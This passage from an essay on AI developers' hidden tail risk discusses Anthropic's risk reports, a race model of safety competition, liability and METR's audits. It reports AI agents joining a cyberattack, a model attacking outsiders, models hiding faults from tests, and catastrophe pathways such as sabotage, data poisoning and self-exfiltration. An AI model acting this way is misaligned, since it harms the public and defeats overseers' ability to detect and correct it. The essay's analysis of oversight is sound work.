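The Hugging Face attack falls in between. METR found that agents joined in despite recognizing that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. A developer could test a single agent for that willingness by giving it an impossible task, and removing it would have prevented the attack even if nobody had foreseen the message board. But single-agent results would have greatly understated what the group could do, so a developer can find a cause in ordinary conditions and know what to fix without knowing how urgent the fix is.

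### How Anthropic argues about faults it has not seen

In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The rating had to account for faults nobody had observed. Among these faults, Anthropic distinguishes context-dependent misalignment from pervasive misalignment, which appears across a wide range of inputs.

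Anthropic considers it very unlikely that severe pervasive misalignment has escaped notice, partly because its earlier models had similar training and did not show it. When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned in this way, the misalignment was not subtle, though Anthropic is less confident in this argument since the Hugging Face attack. It also thinks that a model is very unlikely to behave badly in use if nothing similar appeared in training, and that its assessments provided many opportunities to detect any fault. It makes parallel arguments about context-dependent misalignment but accepts that they are weaker.

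Clean tests are much weaker evidence against a rare fault than against a pervasive one. Suppose there is a 10% chance before testing that a model has a fault. If the fault is pervasive and appears in one conversation in 100, then 1,000 clean tests reduce that chance to about one in 200,000. If the fault is context-dependent and appears in one conversation in 10 million, a million clean tests reduce it only to 9.1%.

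Even for pervasive faults, the inference holds only if the model cannot hide them. If there were a 50% chance that a model with the fault would hide it in every test, the same 1,000 clean tests would leave the probability of the fault at 5.3%. Anthropic therefore relies heavily on its claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. Its April risk update on Claude Mythos Preview had already examined related abilities in separate sections on opaque reasoning and secret keeping.

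The comparison with earlier models holds only while new cases resemble old ones, which was also the weakness of OFHEO's old mortgage data. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, for example, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders. This fault was context-dependent, though not catastrophic, and nothing in the record of earlier models had suggested it. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts of the institute's July incident when it published the Risk Report.

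Anthropic also has to show that it has considered the right kinds of harm. It lists eight pathways to catastrophe. A model might hold back effort on safety research in general or sabotage particular projects. It might plant hidden flaws in code or corrupt training data to help later models. It might copy itself to outside computers, keep running unnoticed inside the company, or undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Anthropic's argument that the list is sufficient is essentially that it thought carefully and these were the pathways it could find.

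The same kind of reasoning failed when the Federal Reserve drew up its list of top risks in 2021. Anthropic's list has one advantage, because it describes kinds of harm rather than the events that might trigger them. A model might copy itself to outside computers because of a shutdown order, a particular date or a mistaken belief, and the same entry would cover all three. But the list leaves out honest errors and most failures that arise from interaction, because this part of the Risk Report deals only with misalignment. The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit neatly under any of the eight headings either, though it wasn't the kind of catastrophe they are meant to cover.

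Another argument applies even to situations that nobody thought to simulate. Anthropic points out that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through any of these pathways, and judges that current models are not capable enough. If a plan had ten independent steps and a model had a 50% chance of completing each one, the plan would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. With a 90% chance at each step, it would succeed about once in three attempts.

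## Whether competition lets developers use these advantages, and who sees the evidence

Anthropic's argument from limited capability gets weaker as its models improve, and competition pushes every developer to improve its models quickly. The methods for finding hidden tail risk also take time and computing power. A developer that spends three months searching for rare failures may have nothing to show its customers, while a rival has used those months to improve its product. A developer could therefore have far better tools than any investor and still have little reason to use them or act on the results.

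### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013, published in *AI and Society* in 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety.

- A team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ.
- Its safety level, s, is its own choice, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
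- The team with the highest value of c − s wins the race.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

A team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, while a team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins. μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest.

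Suppose two teams don't know how capable either of them is. They choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the extra wins are worth εse/μ. But the team would have won half the races anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/2. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

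se/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e).

With μ and e both equal to 1, the safety level s is one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If both teams chose complete safety, they would be better off, because each would still win half the races and none would end in disaster. But if one team chose complete safety, the other could gain by reducing its own safety a little, so neither team stays at complete safety.

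The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster for different races.

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and in these examples more teams make it more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised that knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity. If it chose a higher level, the second team would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking. A leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 would therefore choose a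 safety level of 0.3.

Public tests show today's developers roughly where their rivals stand, although developers keep their strongest models private for a while. The last column is probably the closest to their situation. The model's other assumptions fit less well. It has one finish line, whereas a developer that falls behind with one release can catch up with the next. It also has no customers who would pay more for a safer product and no government that could punish a reckless team. But if AI systems increasingly build their successors, an early lead could grow instead of shrinking, and the race would look more like the model.

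The teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking, whereas a developer whose AI has hidden tail risk does not. The developer may believe it has chosen a safety level of 0.9 when the true level is 0.7, so its ignorance adds to the danger from competition.

Under the same formulas, if better inspection and simulation tools halved the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety, the effect would be the same as doubling μ from 1 to 2. For two fully informed teams with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 42%, but the teams would still stop well short of complete safety.

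### Who pays when a model fails

An investor in a hedge fund can usually lose no more than the money invested, and can spread that money across many funds. Someone who puts 1% of their savings into each of 100 funds, each with a 10% chance of ruin a year, will lose about 10% of their savings in an average year but will almost never lose everything, provided the funds don't collapse together. Bystanders harmed by an AI model can't limit what they have at stake or spread it.

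The developer's own loss is capped too, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

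Suppose a developer worth $200 billion can earn $500 million by releasing a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $800 billion of damage. The expected damage is $800 million, so the release is a bad bet for society. But the developer can lose at most $200 billion, so its expected loss is at most $200 million. On average it comes out at least $300 million ahead, even if a court would make it pay everything it has.

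For smaller harms, liability can give a developer a reason to look for failures. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. But a rule based on what a company could foresee can also discourage testing, because a developer that searches for failures creates a record of what it knew. Such a rule encourages testing only if courts also hold developers responsible for failures that a reasonable search would have found.

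Strict liability avoids this problem, because the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that strict rules take effect in the European Union on December 9, 2026. However, the EU's product liability directive generally excuses a company if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense could cover some of the tail risk that is hardest to find.

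A cautious competitor also falls behind faster in AI than in finance. The hedge funds with the most tail risk in Agarwal and colleagues' data earned 4.68% a year more than those with the least. At that rate, a cautious fund would be about 20% behind after five years and might lose clients, but it could recover when a crash hit the others.

An AI developer has less time. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. At twice the speed, a three-month delay gives up as much progress as a six-month delay did before. And if a rival's failure does irreversible harm to everyone, the cautious developer can't count on a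 recovery.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Developers publish frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they require before release. Some have explicitly taken competition into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and announce the change. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

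The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, on the reasoning that if a rival was already endangering the world, Anthropic would add little to the risk by relaxing its safeguards.

That reasoning can be right for each developer individually but fail when they all follow it. Suppose five developers each run a 0.1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, and one lets its risk rise to 1%. The total is then about 1.4%. If the other four each let their risk rise to 0.5%, each still has half the first developer's risk and has added only 0.4 percentage points, but the total has risen to about 3%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would prevent this only if the company also considered how other developers would respond to its decision.

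Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports complaints by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety policy. One is that the third version of the policy drops Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Another is that a separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei answered that Anthropic needed both changes for flexibility.

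Flexibility is useful because a rule written two years earlier may address the wrong danger. But a promise to stop matters most when the developer has a lot to lose by stopping, and if the developer can revise the promise at that point, rivals and the public can learn little from it about what the developer will do. In the race model, a team's safety level affects its rivals' choices only if they can rely on it.

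Amodei's broader defense is that a leading company can get others to raise their standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He concedes that commercial pressure to lower standards is also very real, and that staying in front speeds up the whole field.

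The race model partly supports him. When everyone knows everyone's capability, a larger lead lets the leader choose a higher safety level, and the second team's precautions don't matter because that team never wins. But a company has to build a lead before it can use it to improve safety. If it keeps using its extra time to extend the lead, the model gives no reason to expect a safer result.

### When developers have slowed down

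Competition has not always stopped developers from holding back a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September instead of launching it, which the race model would not predict from a team under heavy pressure. But the delay was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the faults that led it to shelve the earlier model had shown up in tests and would have annoyed customers.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents. In this part of training, a model learns from scores for its own work, so slowing it directly delays better models. Amodei also points to sacrifices by Anthropic, among which Mowshowitz lists the delay of a Mythos model, very aggressive filters against biological weapons, and a refusal to sell to companies based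 in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. No company can do this alone. If a slowdown applied to every developer, none could get ahead by refusing to wait.

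Amodei made a similar case in his September essay, proposing that each company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Pacing in this sense means leaving enough time to align and safeguard a model and for outsiders to confirm the work, rather than halting training. Some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back a product.

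In his November essay, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At twice the earlier pace of progress, a company that waited 90 days alone would forgo what used to be about six months of progress. If every company waited, their order would stay the same.

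Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, often to keep out competitors. Constantin reported that in September Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished and stop asking for anything in return. He wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to restrain developers. In an interview that month, reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

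Sacks has a point about who would benefit, since large developers can bear the cost of auditors and waiting periods more easily than new ones, and a rule that froze the current ranking would favor the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects from the opposite side, doubting that the industry should police itself. He agrees that companies racing for customers and investors will produce terrible results, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

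Sacks's alternative is weakened by the cap on what a developer can lose. He also advises a company to slow down unilaterally, which the race model predicts it won't do under enough pressure. We can't use the model to judge whether a particular approval system would be honest or competent, so it answers only part of his objection.

For now, the main American agreement relies on the companies to police themselves. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's later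 proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic.

### The developer as fund manager

A developer choosing among its models is like an investor, except that it can inspect the models' internals and run them as often as it likes. The developer is like a fund manager in its relationship with the public. It knows what its tests covered and what they found, and it earns money when other people trust the product. Customers, neighbors and governments see the model's track record and whatever the company decides to publish.

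This affects the incentive to look for failures. In a hypothetical group of 200 developers, each has a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous fault. Half of them run a thorough audit that catches 80% of such faults, and they scrap the models that fail. The other half barely look. Every developer that releases a model makes the same statement, that it found no serious problem.

The careful developers release 92 models, of which 2 are faulty. The careless ones release 100, of which 10 are faulty. Someone who can't tell the two groups apart has to treat every release as having a 12 in 192, or 6%, chance of a dangerous fault. The careful developers get no credit for reducing their own rate to about 2%, and the careless ones look safer than they are. The more an audit costs, the harder it is for a careful company to keep paying for it.

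According to Foster and Young, deterring fakers requires transparency about positions and strategies. The public therefore needs that transparency from the developer, even if the developer can easily inspect its own model. An outsider who could examine and vouch for the evidence would let the public tell which developers are careful. METR has come closest to doing this for Anthropic.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

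METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports three times between May and November 2026. Each time it agreed that the risk was low or very low but had reservations about the case or its details.

| Review | What METR saw | Its main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| May, on AI automating research | The February report and some non-public material | The evidence in the report did not support the conclusion |
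| October, on misalignment | Only Anthropic's internal version of the August report | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November, on AI automating research | The private August report and extensive internal data | Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

In May, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer. It also thought the survey was too small and coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research.

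That last piece of evidence is a track record, but a better one than a fund's months without a large loss. If a model could automate a whole field of research, someone would very likely use it to do so, and the result would be hard to miss. A disposition to misbehave in one situation in ten million leaves no such sign.

The October review dealt with that kind of disposition. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training counted for less. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

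A small fund that sells puts can't bring down the financial system, whatever its manager is like. Its size is a good reason not to worry about it this year, but it is no evidence about the manager, and it stops being reassuring if the fund doubles every few months. The same weakness applies when people agree that a model's risk is low because it can't yet do enough harm.

The October review was also light, relying solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could redact the review or block its publication, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions and that METR changed none of its conclusions. The internal report included examples missing from the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

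### What the public could not read

METR had far better access for its November assessment. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on tests, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

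METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it said Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

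Secrecy had mattered less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report said otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to METR's conclusions.

Anthropic's reason for the November redactions is plausible on its face. If a fund published its best trades, others would soon copy them, and evidence about how AI speeds up research could help a rival copy Anthropic in the same way. The race model also gives a public-interest argument for secrecy, because teams in it often take more risks when they know more about everyone's capability. But evidence about how fast Anthropic is moving is also evidence about how much danger it is creating, so competition gives the company a reason to hide facts that outsiders need to judge whether competition has gone too far.

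Public versions can leave out uncertainty that private versions include. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain and included the line "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

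METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The managers of Structured Alpha altered their figures before investors could see them. Anthropic did much better by giving an outsider, METR, the less flattering version and letting it report the difference, but the public can't see the documents and still has to trust METR's reading of them.

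Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as a trade-off. He also endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company and read the whole report. Legislators could then examine the evidence without Anthropic having to share it with rivals.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei wants to make access like this permanent by embedding evaluators inside each leading developer, with roughly the access of an employee. They would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He compares them to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for others.

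Outside scrutiny has already revealed problems that developers had missed. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered the gap in its search that had hidden the fourth Claude break-in, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in which evaluators spent three weeks attacking a developer's internal monitoring, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, and found new vulnerabilities both times.

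In September 2026 the writer SE Gyges objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has neither the independence nor the authority the role requires.

The evidence on METR's independence is mixed. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data. It had raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it doesn't need a developer's fees. But it does need access, which developers grant by agreement. An evaluator that expects to come back next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if nobody mentions it. Published reviews as blunt as the October one suggest that this pressure has not silenced METR, although outsiders can't see what a more hostile evaluator would have written.

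The objection about authority is stronger. A bank supervisor works for the state. The bank can't choose a different one or redact the findings before they reach the regulator, and the regulator can order the bank to raise capital or change its practices. METR can publish what Anthropic allows and say that something is missing, but it can't delay a release. Amodei's proposed legislation would fill part of this gap by requiring embedded evaluators and giving the government power to block training, but the commitment Anthropic has made so far does neither.

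Bank supervisors can also check specific figures, by comparing a bank's capital with a legal minimum and recalculating its losses in a given scenario. Cotra argues that the science can't yet support the audits of AI companies that people discuss, since developers don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. Even an evaluator who worked inside the company and attended every meeting would have to rely on judgment that other people could not easily check.

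Access and legal power also do not guarantee that anyone will act. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had both, yet they let the bank's good results count against their concerns. An evaluator inside an AI company would be tempted to do the same whenever a model with a worrying internal record had behaved well in a billion conversations.
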